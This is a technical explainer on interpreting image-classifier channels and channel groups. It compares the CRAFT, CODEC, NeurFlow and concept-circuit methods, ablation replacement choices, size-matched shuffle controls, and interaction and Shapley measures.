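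A Sobol index measures how much a group matters but not whether it raises or lowers the logit, so a signed contribution needs a separate calculation. For example, the outputs $3M_1 - M_2$ and $3M_1 + M_2$ both have indices of 9/10 and 1/10, because variance depends on the squares of the coefficients. The index also counts each interaction in full for every group involved, so the indices can add up to more than one. For $Y = M_1 M_2$, each group has an index of 4/7.

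Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices to measure each group's importance because gradients in large networks are noisy, particularly far from the output. They compared these indices with the directional derivatives of TCAV, an earlier method for measuring the effect of concepts that people choose in advance. On more than 100,000 images, they removed groups in order of importance and recorded the change in the network's output. The output fell faster when they ordered the groups by Sobol index than when they used the directional derivatives.

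CRAFT can also split a group that is hard to understand. It takes the 10% of crops where the group is most strongly present and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer. It uses an earlier layer because layers near the output tend to merge the different features of a class to separate that class from the others.

Fel and colleagues tested these smaller groups with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different group. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original groups and 74.8% with the smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other participants improved significantly, from 61.1% to 67.0%. In another task, both audiences placed a crop with the smaller group, rather than the larger one it came from, in about three quarters of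 their answers.

Another experiment tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers on new images. For a classifier that separates huskies from wolves, participants without explanations were right 56% to 66% of the time over three sessions, while those with CRAFT were right 91% to 97% of the time. For red foxes and kit foxes, participants with CRAFT were right 49% to 57% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for those without explanations. None of the other methods beat that baseline either. The fox test involved more complex errors between similar animals, while the husky test involved spotting a bias in the classifier. Explaining why a network confuses two similar dog breeds may be closer to the fox test.

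NMF may also miss properties that vary between two opposites. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built an artificial layer of 28 edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). Independent component analysis, which allows negative values, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis recovered two, and NMF recovered none. Dey and colleagues suggest that NMF may have failed because it doesn't allow negative values. A floppy ear is present or absent and has no obvious opposite, so this result may not apply to groups for animal parts.

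### CODEC: grouping channels by their contributions

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presented CODEC, a method that groups channels by their effects on the output. The paper applied CODEC to ResNet-50, using the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

For each image, CODEC uses integrated gradients with ten steps to compute how much each unit in a layer contributes to the network's highest logit. The supplement derives a version for a path through pixel space, which has the same formula as the conductance of Dhamdhere and colleagues. CODEC then adds up the contributions within each channel to produce a table with one row per channel and one column per image. Computing these tables for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took about four hours on one graphics processor.

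The next step looks for combinations of channels that recur across images, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a few active patterns. Its encoder receives the list $c$ of channel contributions for one image and computes a list $z$ of loadings, one for each pattern. A threshold sets the weak loadings to zero. The decoder adds up the remaining patterns in proportion to their loadings:

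$$\hat c = D z$$

Training adjusts the encoder and $D$ to reduce the squared error $\|c - Dz\|^2$. Melander and colleagues call each column of $D$ a mode, which is a group of channels that each have a non-negative weight.

Like NMF, this decoder only adds patterns together. But NMF used six groups for 528 channels to describe the dog-and-cat photograph, while CODEC has three times as many modes as channels and uses only a few for each image. The modes reproduced the contributions well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). Different random starting points gave nearly the same results for each class.

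The autoencoder isn't given the class names. After training it, Melander and colleagues checked whether each mode's loadings were higher on images of a given class. Modes from contributions matched classes more closely than individual channels did. They also matched classes more closely than modes from an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in the middle layers.

#### Positive and negative contributions

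Melander and colleagues also added up the positive and negative contributions of each channel separately. In early layers the two totals were strongly correlated, so a channel that raised the target logit a lot at some positions also lowered it a lot at others. In deeper layers the correlation was weaker, and more channels had contributions of mainly one sign. One explanation they suggest is that neighbouring parts of an image contain similar edges and textures, and early channels need both signs to cancel out the repetition.

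The sign of a whole channel's contribution is therefore less informative in early layers. In a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, a channel could raise the Labrador logit at the puppy's position and lower it at the kitten's, and its total contribution would not show either effect.

The published modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that lower the winning logit. They would miss a group like the sixth one in the dog-and-cat photograph, which favours tiger cat mostly by lowering the Labrador logit. Melander and colleagues also tried the difference between the two highest logits as a target, and the autoencoder reproduced contributions to that difference with an $R^2$ above 0.85 in the four layers they analysed.

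#### Removing the channels of a mode

To test the modes, Melander and colleagues removed channels and measured the network's accuracy. For the class "black widow", a spider, they took the two modes that best matched the class and selected the most salient channels. Removing 2% of channels this way greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network classified black widows accurately but not other classes.

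The researchers repeated the comparison with other classes and with groups based on activations. Ablating the contribution modes removed the network's ability to recognise the target class with fewer channels, and the effect was more specific to that class. This advantage is partly built into the test, because integrated gradients estimates how much the logit depends on a channel, and ablation measures much the same thing. The result still shows that the estimates identify important channels even when many are removed at once. However, the autoencoder's training and the ablation tests both used the validation images, so the tests do not show how well the groups work on new photographs.

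The method also worked for dogs as a whole. Melander and colleagues combined all the modes whose loadings correlated above 0.2 with dog images. Removing the channels of this combined mode from blocks 12 to 15 of ResNet-50 left the network unable to classify dog images but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only those channels had the reverse effect. Accuracy alone does not show whether the network without these channels mistook dogs for other animals or only confused their breeds. Finding out would require comparing the logits.

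CODEC was less effective in ViT-B, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, but contribution modes still did better than activation modes. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation modes that matched a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some features strongly active for a class work against it.

### NeurFlow: tracing a class back through the layers

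*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) searches the network's connections for the channels that matter for a class, then groups those channels by the image patches they respond to. The paper tests this method on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet.

NeurFlow starts from the logit of the chosen class. It finds the 50 patches that raise this logit most, then uses integrated gradients to find the 16 channels in the layer below that have the largest effect on the logit for those patches. It repeats this for each of those channels, using that channel's own 50 patches, and continues down through the network. Cao and colleagues call the selected channels core concept neurons. Ideally, these would be the channels whose removal most changes which patches activate the channel above, but testing every combination would take too long.

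A polysemantic channel may have patches of several kinds, such as cat faces and car fronts. NeurFlow therefore clusters each channel's patches by the average activations they produce, then clusters the resulting sets of patches across channels. Channels with similar sets join the same group, so a polysemantic channel can belong to one group for its cat faces and another for its car fronts.

The main test compared masking the core channels for 50 random classes with masking the same number of random channels. In layer 5a of GoogLeNet, masking the core channels reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random ones had very little effect. Keeping only the core channels also preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

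This shows that NeurFlow finds important channels, but not that it groups them correctly. An example from ResNet-50 tests the groups more directly. For images that the network had wrongly labelled "bee", NeurFlow found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Masking the two misleading groups, petals and backgrounds, changed the network's prediction, while masking random channels barely changed the probabilities.

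Cao and colleagues also checked how well the integrated-gradients scores predict the effect of removing channels on the patches that activate the channel above. When they removed a single channel, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested. The correlation fell as they removed more channels together, up to 50 at a time.

### Granular Concept Circuits: linking the channels active on one image

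In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) take a single image and work forwards through the network. They start from each channel whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of its activations across the whole dataset.

For each starting channel, the method sets the activation to zero and measures how much every channel in the next layer falls. It also compares the images that activate the two channels most strongly. If $T_s$ and $T_t$ are the sets of top images for the source and target channels, their overlap is

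$$\frac{|T_s \cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

The method links two channels only if both the fall and the overlap are large enough, then continues from the newly linked channels. An image usually has several of these linked groups, or circuits. One photograph of a scoreboard had 17, including circuits for its sky background, flags and clock.

Kwon and colleagues removed all the circuits they had found for each of 100 random images and recorded the average logit. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random channels and, separately, the same number of channels from outside the circuits.

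| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.60 on average, compared with 2.35 for random channels. For channels outside the circuits, Kwon and colleagues report a fall of 1.74, although the four values in the table give 1.60. The circuits start from channels that are unusually active on the image, whereas many random channels may already be close to zero, so removing them would have little effect. Removing equally active channels that have no links between them would be a better test of whether the links matter.

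In one of their examples, ResNet-50 had mistaken a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Setting a circuit for soccer-ball features to zero raised the schipperke logit, so the circuit had been lowering it. Doubling the activations in a circuit for schipperke features also raised the schipperke logit.

### Do groups work better than single channels?

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find groups easier to recognise than single channels. They recruited 560 participants for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks. Three members of the team had also worked on CRAFT.

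The study used 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet-50. For each channel, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, used CRAFT to find ten groups in the layer's activations on those images, and kept the group that was most often the strongest. Each participant saw images for either channels or groups, but not both.

In each trial, nine images on one side of the screen activated the channel or group strongly, and nine on the other side activated it weakly. Participants chose which of two further images belonged with the strong ones, so guessing would be right half the time. If all the weak images show monkeys, a participant can reject an image of a monkey without working out what the strong images have in common. To reduce this problem, the weak images in the second experiment came from the same classes as the strong ones, or from related classes. The third experiment added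 generated pictures of what the channel or group responds to.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct with groups | Correct with single channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Similar classes on both sides | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| With generated pictures | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% |

Groups did better by a statistically significant margin in all three experiments, and their advantage was larger in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues caution that the task measures how similar the images look, which is only a loose proxy for understanding a feature. People can match images correctly without being able to explain what connects them.

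The team also removed each channel or group and measured how much the logit fell. Removing groups had a larger effect overall, except in the earliest stage of the network. They conclude that the model relies more on groups than on channels. But a group can include activation from many channels, so removing a group may take away more activation than removing a single channel. Comparing removals that take away the same amount of activation would show whether groups are still more important.

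Groups can also describe more of a layer's activity with fewer parts. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and finds that principal components are more complete and more interpretable. Here, an explanation is complete if it accurately reflects what the network does, which is different from the completeness property of integrated gradients. The paper measures completeness by the share of the activations' variance that the most important neurons or components explain, and by removing more and more of them from the network. It tests interpretability with a user study.

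Neurons could not have scored higher than principal components on the variance measure, because principal component analysis maximises the variance explained, so only the size of the gap is informative. Ablation is a fairer test, since a direction with a large variance may have little effect on the logits. A principal component that is easy to recognise at its positive end may also represent something quite different at its negative end.

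Single channels have the advantage of being fixed parts of the network, so using them does not require choosing a number of groups or a fitting method. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study were also right about three quarters of the time with single channels, well above chance.

More detailed descriptions can also make polysemantic neurons easier to understand. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes each neuron with a combination of concepts, which fits its behaviour better than a single concept does. The descriptions were accurate enough to help choose patches that target particular neurons and change the network's answers when pasted into images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and tests the description by predicting the neuron's activation on new images.

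The evidence for studying groups rather than single channels is strongest in the middle and later layers. In early layers, there is little evidence that groups are better, and single channels are simpler to study.

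## Removing a group and measuring the change

Ablation doesn't use the gradient, so it avoids the errors that come from assuming the slope stays constant over a large change. But the result depends on which values replace the group's activations, and replacing a large group can leave the network in a state that no photograph would produce.

Let $a$ be the activations of a layer, and let $\tilde a$ be the same activations after the replacement. The ablation effect of group $G$ on logit $k$ is

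$$E_k(G) = z_k(a) - z_k(\tilde a)$$

A positive effect means that the logit is higher with the group than without it, so the group supports the class. A negative effect means that the group lowers the logit. Papers that report accuracy often subtract in the opposite order, so a drop in accuracy appears as a negative number.

For a group in layer 4d of GoogLeNet, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network, and store the activations of 4d and the logits.
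2. Choose the group and the replacement values before looking at any effects.
3. Replace the group's activations and leave the rest of the layer as it was.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations.
5. Subtract the new logits from the stored ones.

Each group needs one extra run, which gives its effect on all 1,000 logits at once, whereas a gradient covers only one logit.

For a weighted group, such as one of the six NMF groups in the dog-and-cat photograph, step 3 subtracts the group's pattern $v$ from the activations. Because NMF only approximates the activations, the value of $v$ for a unit can be larger than the unit's real activation. The subtraction then leaves a negative number, which a researcher can set to zero.

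### Choosing the replacement values

The simplest way to remove a group is to set its activations to zero. After a ReLU, a channel is zero where it does not detect its feature, so the change in the logits shows the effect of the group's activation on this photograph relative to no activation. Replacing the activations with their averages over many images shows the effect relative to the group's usual activation.

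The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a floppy-ear channel has activation $a = 1$ on a photograph of a beagle whose ears are mostly hidden. The channel's average activation over dog photographs is 3, and the beagle logit is $z = 5 + 0.5a$.

| State of the channel | Activation | Beagle logit | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 5.5 | |
| Replaced with zero | 0 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
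| Replaced with its average | 3 | 6.5 | −1.0 |

Both effects are correct. The channel adds half a point to the beagle logit, which is one point less than it adds on a typical dog photograph. The measured effect also depends on which images are averaged. Most ImageNet photographs contain no floppy ears, so the channel's average over the whole dataset might be only 0.2. Replacing the channel's activation with that average would give an effect of +0.4.

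A researcher can also copy the group's activations from another image. If that image shows a kitten, the effect measures how much higher the beagle logit is with the group's puppy activations than with its kitten activations. The effect depends on the image chosen, so researchers usually repeat the replacement with many random images. When the logit is a linear function of the group's activations, the mean of these effects equals the effect of replacing the activations with their average. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, suppose the logit is $z = \max(0, a-1)$ and the original activation $a$ is 1. Replacing it with activations of 0 and 4 from two other images gives effects of 0 and −3, with a mean of −1.5. Replacing it with their average, 2, gives an effect of −1.

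Projection removes a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, instead of a set of channels. Let $u$ be the mixture's list of weights, scaled to length one. At each image position, projection subtracts the part of the activations that lies along $u$:

$$\tilde a = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

Afterwards $\tilde a \cdot u = 0$, so measuring along $u$ cannot detect the mixture. A variant replaces $a$ inside the brackets with $a - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation. This sets the amount of the mixture to its average instead of zero.

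Projection has two drawbacks for groups like those from NMF. It can produce negative activations. For example, projecting $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ out of $a = (0, 2)$ gives $(-1, 1)$. It also removes part of every other group that uses the same channels. If the mixtures for floppy ears and brown fur share a channel, projecting out the ear mixture also removes some of the fur mixture. Subtracting the ear group's own pattern leaves the fur group's pattern unchanged.

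Neither zero nor the average always does less damage as a replacement value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that the average did significantly more damage than zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used smaller networks without convolutions and found that the average did slightly less damage in a few cases.

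### Unfamiliar states

Training adjusts the later layers to the combinations of activations that photographs produce. A close-up of a dog's head usually activates channels for the snout, eyes and fur together. If a researcher sets the snout channels to zero at all 196 positions, each remaining activation is ordinary on its own, but few photographs would produce this combination.

Replacing activations with one average per channel creates a different unrealistic pattern, in which each channel has the same moderate activation everywhere, in the sky as well as on the dog. Activations from another image are realistic in themselves, but they may represent a snout where this photograph shows grass.

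Removing a group can lower a class's logit because the network has lost evidence for the class, or because the later layers respond badly to an input unlike any they received in training. The ablation effect is the exact change in the logit either way, but it supports the claim that the group provided evidence for the class only in the first case.

### Selective channels and the accuracy of single classes

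Most early ablation experiments measured accuracy instead of logits. They led to a dispute in 2018 over whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter to the network.

Morcos and colleagues removed single units from a small network for handwritten digits and single channels from two convolutional networks, one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They compared the damage with each unit's or channel's class selectivity:

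$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation for the class with the highest average, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over all other classes. A channel that responds only to beagles has a selectivity of 1. One that responds equally to all 118 domestic dog classes and to nothing else still has a selectivity of about 0.79, so the index does not sharply distinguish breed detectors from general dog detectors.

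Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablation caused. Its correlation with this damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

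*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measures how removing a channel changes accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, one channel responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Large losses like these barely change overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

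With hundreds of classes, the worst loss for any one class will be fairly large by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing channels with removing random directions. They rotated the layer's coordinates at random, set one new coordinate to zero and rotated back, which is the same as projecting out a random direction. The worst class losses were smaller for random directions than for real channels.

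They also removed groups of channels, building each group one channel at a time by adding the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because a channel can matter greatly for a few classes and hardly at all on average. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), which shares two authors with that earlier study, reports a weak but significant correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss that removing it causes in any one class. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

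Pooling channels from different layers can also hide or reverse the relationship between selectivity and ablation damage within each layer. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, but Morcos and colleagues found that ablation does more damage in early layers. Amjad and colleagues confirmed that selectivity does not predict damage across a whole network, but within a single layer of their ReLU networks, removing the more selective units did more harm.

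*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the most selective channels from ResNet-50 hurt overall accuracy less than removing random ones, except in the last of the network's four modules, where it hurt more. In the earlier modules, selective channels mattered most during the first few passes through the training data.

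A group's effect therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from its selectivity. Weight size is also an unreliable guide, at least for single connections. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found that at most about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that mattered most for accuracy.

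### Removing sets of channels

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a few channels account for most of a network's ability to recognise a class. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. For each class, they used training images to rank the channels by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to recognise that class. They then removed sets of channels and measured the effect on other images, so that chance losses in the training images would not inflate the result.

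The four most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from all other places (chance is 50%) and at classifying all 365 places (chance is 0.27%).

| Channels removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
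| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Within this layer, a small set of channels was therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class. As with the black widow ablation in ResNet-50, accuracy does not show whether the removed channels raised the class's own logit or lowered the logits of other classes.

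*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) describes a later experiment that happened to involve dogs. The researchers trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without their labels, then added a simple classifier for the 1,000 classes. They found units that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes or words, and set those units to zero throughout the network.

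The classes that lost the most accuracy when the face units were removed included several dog breeds and classes whose photographs often contain people, such as "seat belt". The ten most affected classes lost an average of 53.2 points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. Removing scene units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used separate images to pick the ten classes and to measure their losses. Removing random groups with the same number of units in each layer caused no comparable pattern across classes. The face units probably also helped the network recognise dogs' faces, so a group's name may not cover all the classes it supports.

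In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed groups of filters from VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier with 16 convolutional layers. They built a group around each filter in turn by adding the filters with the most similar weights. Each group made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of a layer.

Removing larger groups generally reduced accuracy more, but the effect differed greatly between layers. Accuracy fell most after removals in layers 33 and 46 (the numbering also counts steps other than convolutions). In layer 40, raising the share removed from 10% to 25% made almost no difference. The losses also varied by class, and accuracy improved for some classes, so a group can help the network recognise some classes and hinder it with others.

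Meyes and colleagues removed filters by setting their weights and constants to zero. However, their version of VGG-19 follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and adds a constant. Unless they also zeroed that step, some removed channels may have output a positive constant instead of zero.

They then retrained the layers after the damage. With a quarter of the filters missing from layer 33 or layer 46, one pass through the training images restored top-5 accuracy to within one percentage point of its original level. Even after repeated rounds of removal and retraining had eliminated about 80% of a layer's filters, accuracy recovered to within four points. A large effect from removing a group therefore shows that the trained network depends on that group, but not that the task requires it.

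### Separating a group's content from the size of the disturbance

Kwon and colleagues removed random channels as a control, which matches the number of channels but not how active they are. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduced a control that keeps the size of the disturbance the same.

The experiments tested five ImageNet classifiers on all 50,000 validation images. DeiT-Small and Swin-T are vision transformers, which use attention to exchange information between image patches. The other three are different sizes of MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba, a method that reads the patches in sequence. Each network keeps a list of numbers for every patch, and each block adds its output to those numbers.

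For the ablation, Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$, which changes the output by $\Delta = \bar x - x$. For the control, they shuffled the entries of $\Delta$ among the channels before adding them to $x$. For example, if $x = (4, 1, 0)$ and $\bar x = (1, 1, 3)$, then $\Delta = (-3, 0, 3)$. One shuffled version is $(0, 3, -3)$, which changes the output to $(4, 4, -3)$. Both changes have length $\sqrt{18}$ and are made at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to removing what the block computed.

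The content effect is the difference in damage:

$$C = \text{accuracy after shuffling} - \text{accuracy after real ablation}$$

A positive $C$ means that losing the block's content did more harm than a disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia averaged the control over ten shuffles for each block. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with differences calculated from the unrounded values.

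| Network and block | Loss from real ablation | Loss from shuffling | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |
| MambaVision-T, costliest block | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, last block | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |

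In DeiT-Small's second layer, a shuffled disturbance also caused more than half of the damage, but the remaining 4.2 points depended on what the layer had computed. The largest positive effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point. The negative values mean that shuffling can do more damage than ablation, because it can move a large change into a channel that normally varies little. The control can therefore also put the network in an unfamiliar state.

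For MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three, the average content effect over all 12 blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. In an ordinary ablation study, the block whose removal did the most damage would have counted as the most important, but a meaningless disturbance of the same size did at least as much damage.

Kousar and Zia checked this result with two other replacements. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen changes, which leaves each change in its own channel, gave nearly the same average. Copying the block's output from another image did more damage, as one would expect, because two random outputs typically differ about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as one output differs from the average. The blocks ranked almost exactly as they had under ordinary ablation.

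The three MambaVision models lost only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average when a single block was removed, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Because there was so little damage to explain, the near-zero result does not mean that MambaVision's blocks compute nothing useful. Relative to the damage, the typical content effect was 0.20 in MambaVision-T and 0.24 in Swin-T, but 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

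Accuracy can also miss changes that do not alter the top answer. In MambaVision-T, the effects of real and shuffled ablation on the log probability of the correct class differed in almost every block, by up to about 0.1. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes hardly differed, so Kousar and Zia interpret the difference in log probability as a change in the network's confidence.

Removing many blocks together gave a much clearer result than removing them one at a time. In MambaVision-T, the losses from removing each of the six attention blocks alone added up to 2.96 points, while removing all six at once caused a loss of 20.58 points, 7.0 times as much. For the six Mamba blocks, the joint loss was 3.90 points, 3.7 times the sum of the individual losses. Across the three MambaVision sizes, the joint loss ranged from 3.7 to 8.4 times that sum.

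For these groups, Kousar and Zia used two versions of the control. With a separate shuffle for each block, disturbing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 4.22 points. Separate shuffles also destroy any alignment between the blocks' changes, and aligned changes can add up from block to block. With one shuffle shared by all the blocks at the same resolution, the loss was 7.81 points. The real ablation caused a loss 12.77 points larger than that, so neither the size nor the alignment of the changes explains most of the damage, which testing blocks only one at a time would have missed.

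### The same control for a group of channels

Kousar and Zia removed whole blocks and measured accuracy over all classes, not groups of channels and the logits of dog breeds. Their networks also differ from GoogLeNet. The control itself can be adapted to a group in layer 4d. Let $\Delta = \tilde a - a$ be the change from removing the group, and let $\Pi_m \Delta$ be the same change after shuffle number $m$. With $M$ shuffles, the content effect on logit $k$ is

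$$C_k(G) = E_k(G) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[z_k(a) - z_k(a + \Pi_m\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose removing a floppy-ear group lowers the beagle logit by 2.0, and the shuffled changes lower it by 0.4 on average. The content effect is the difference, 1.6, so most of the drop depends on which channels the researcher removed. If the shuffled changes instead lower the logit by 1.9, the content effect is only 0.1, and the drop is weak evidence that the group matters for the beagle class in particular.

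The shuffle should move the changes to channels outside the group but keep them at the same image positions. Shuffling within the group would test only whether it matters how much each channel changes, and moving changes from the puppy to the kitten would disturb activations for a different animal.

Layer 4d's activations pass through a ReLU, so unlike the outputs of transformer blocks, they cannot be negative. This limits the control, which applies the ablation's changes to other channels. Removing an activation of 4 is a change of −4, and adding that to a channel with an activation of 1 gives −3, which layer 4d never produces. Setting the result to zero would make the control smaller than the real ablation. It is better to move each change only to a channel whose activation is at least as large as the amount removed. Where no such channel exists, the researcher can remove half of the group's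 activation and halve the control to match.

A single shuffle is not enough to estimate the content effect reliably. In Swin-T's first block, one shuffle gave an estimate of +1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was +0.32. The loss from shuffling that block had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so a different single shuffle could easily have given a negative estimate.

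## Why a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects

Removing two groups of units together can lower a logit by more than the two separate removals do in total, or by less. The gap is the interaction between the groups. With $E_k$ for the ablation effect on logit $k$, it is

$$I_k(A,B) = E_k(A \cup B) - E_k(A) - E_k(B)$$

A positive interaction means that removing two units together lowers the logit by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. For a larger group, the interaction is the effect of removing the whole group minus the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone.

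Groups in the same layer interact through the ReLUs and max-pooling steps between that layer and the logits. GoogLeNet has none of these after module 5b, so groups there do not interact. Interactions can be large elsewhere. In MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type together caused a loss several times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone.

Activation times gradient cannot detect an interaction. It defines a group's contribution as the sum of its units' contributions, so the interaction always comes out as zero.

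### A redundant pair and a complementary pair

Suppose a logit depends on two units, $a$ and $b$, which both have an activation of 1. In a redundant pair, either unit is enough:

$$z = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

For example, one unit might detect a dog's floppy left ear and another its floppy right ear, where detecting either ear raises the beagle logit from 0 to 1 and detecting both raises it no further. Removing either unit alone leaves the logit at 1, so each single removal has an effect of 0. Removing both lowers the logit to 0, an effect of 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects, or 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

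In a complementary pair, the logit rises only if both units are active:

$$z = \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

A single ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1 computes this function. An example, again hypothetical, could be a dog-head unit that activates only when both an ear and a snout are present. Removing either input unit, or both, lowers the logit from 1 to 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

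*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the redundant pair to show that saturation can make both single removals and gradients misleading. The gradient is zero because $a + b$ is 2, which is past the point where the output stops rising.

The table compares four ways to measure each unit's contribution. In both pairs, the effect of removing the two units together is 1.

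| Measure | Redundant pair: each unit | Sum | Complementary pair: each unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives 0.5 in both cases because the slope is 1 over only half the path, which is the first half for the redundant pair and the second half for the complementary pair.

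Integrated gradients and Shapley values sum to the group's joint effect, but they can assign 0.5 to each of two ear detectors whether the network needs both or only one. Removing each detector separately distinguishes these cases, although the separate effects don't sum to the joint effect. Reporting the single effects alongside the joint effect gives the correct total and shows which case applies.

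Testing pairs of units can also miss a group effect. With three redundant units, $z = \min(1, a + b + c)$, removing any one or two changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three lowers the logit. Interactions can also cancel out, leaving a total of zero. For example, if a logit is the sum of a redundant pair and a complementary pair, the four single effects add up to 2, and the joint effect is also 2.

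### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts of a network, and let $V(S)$ be the output when only the parts in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

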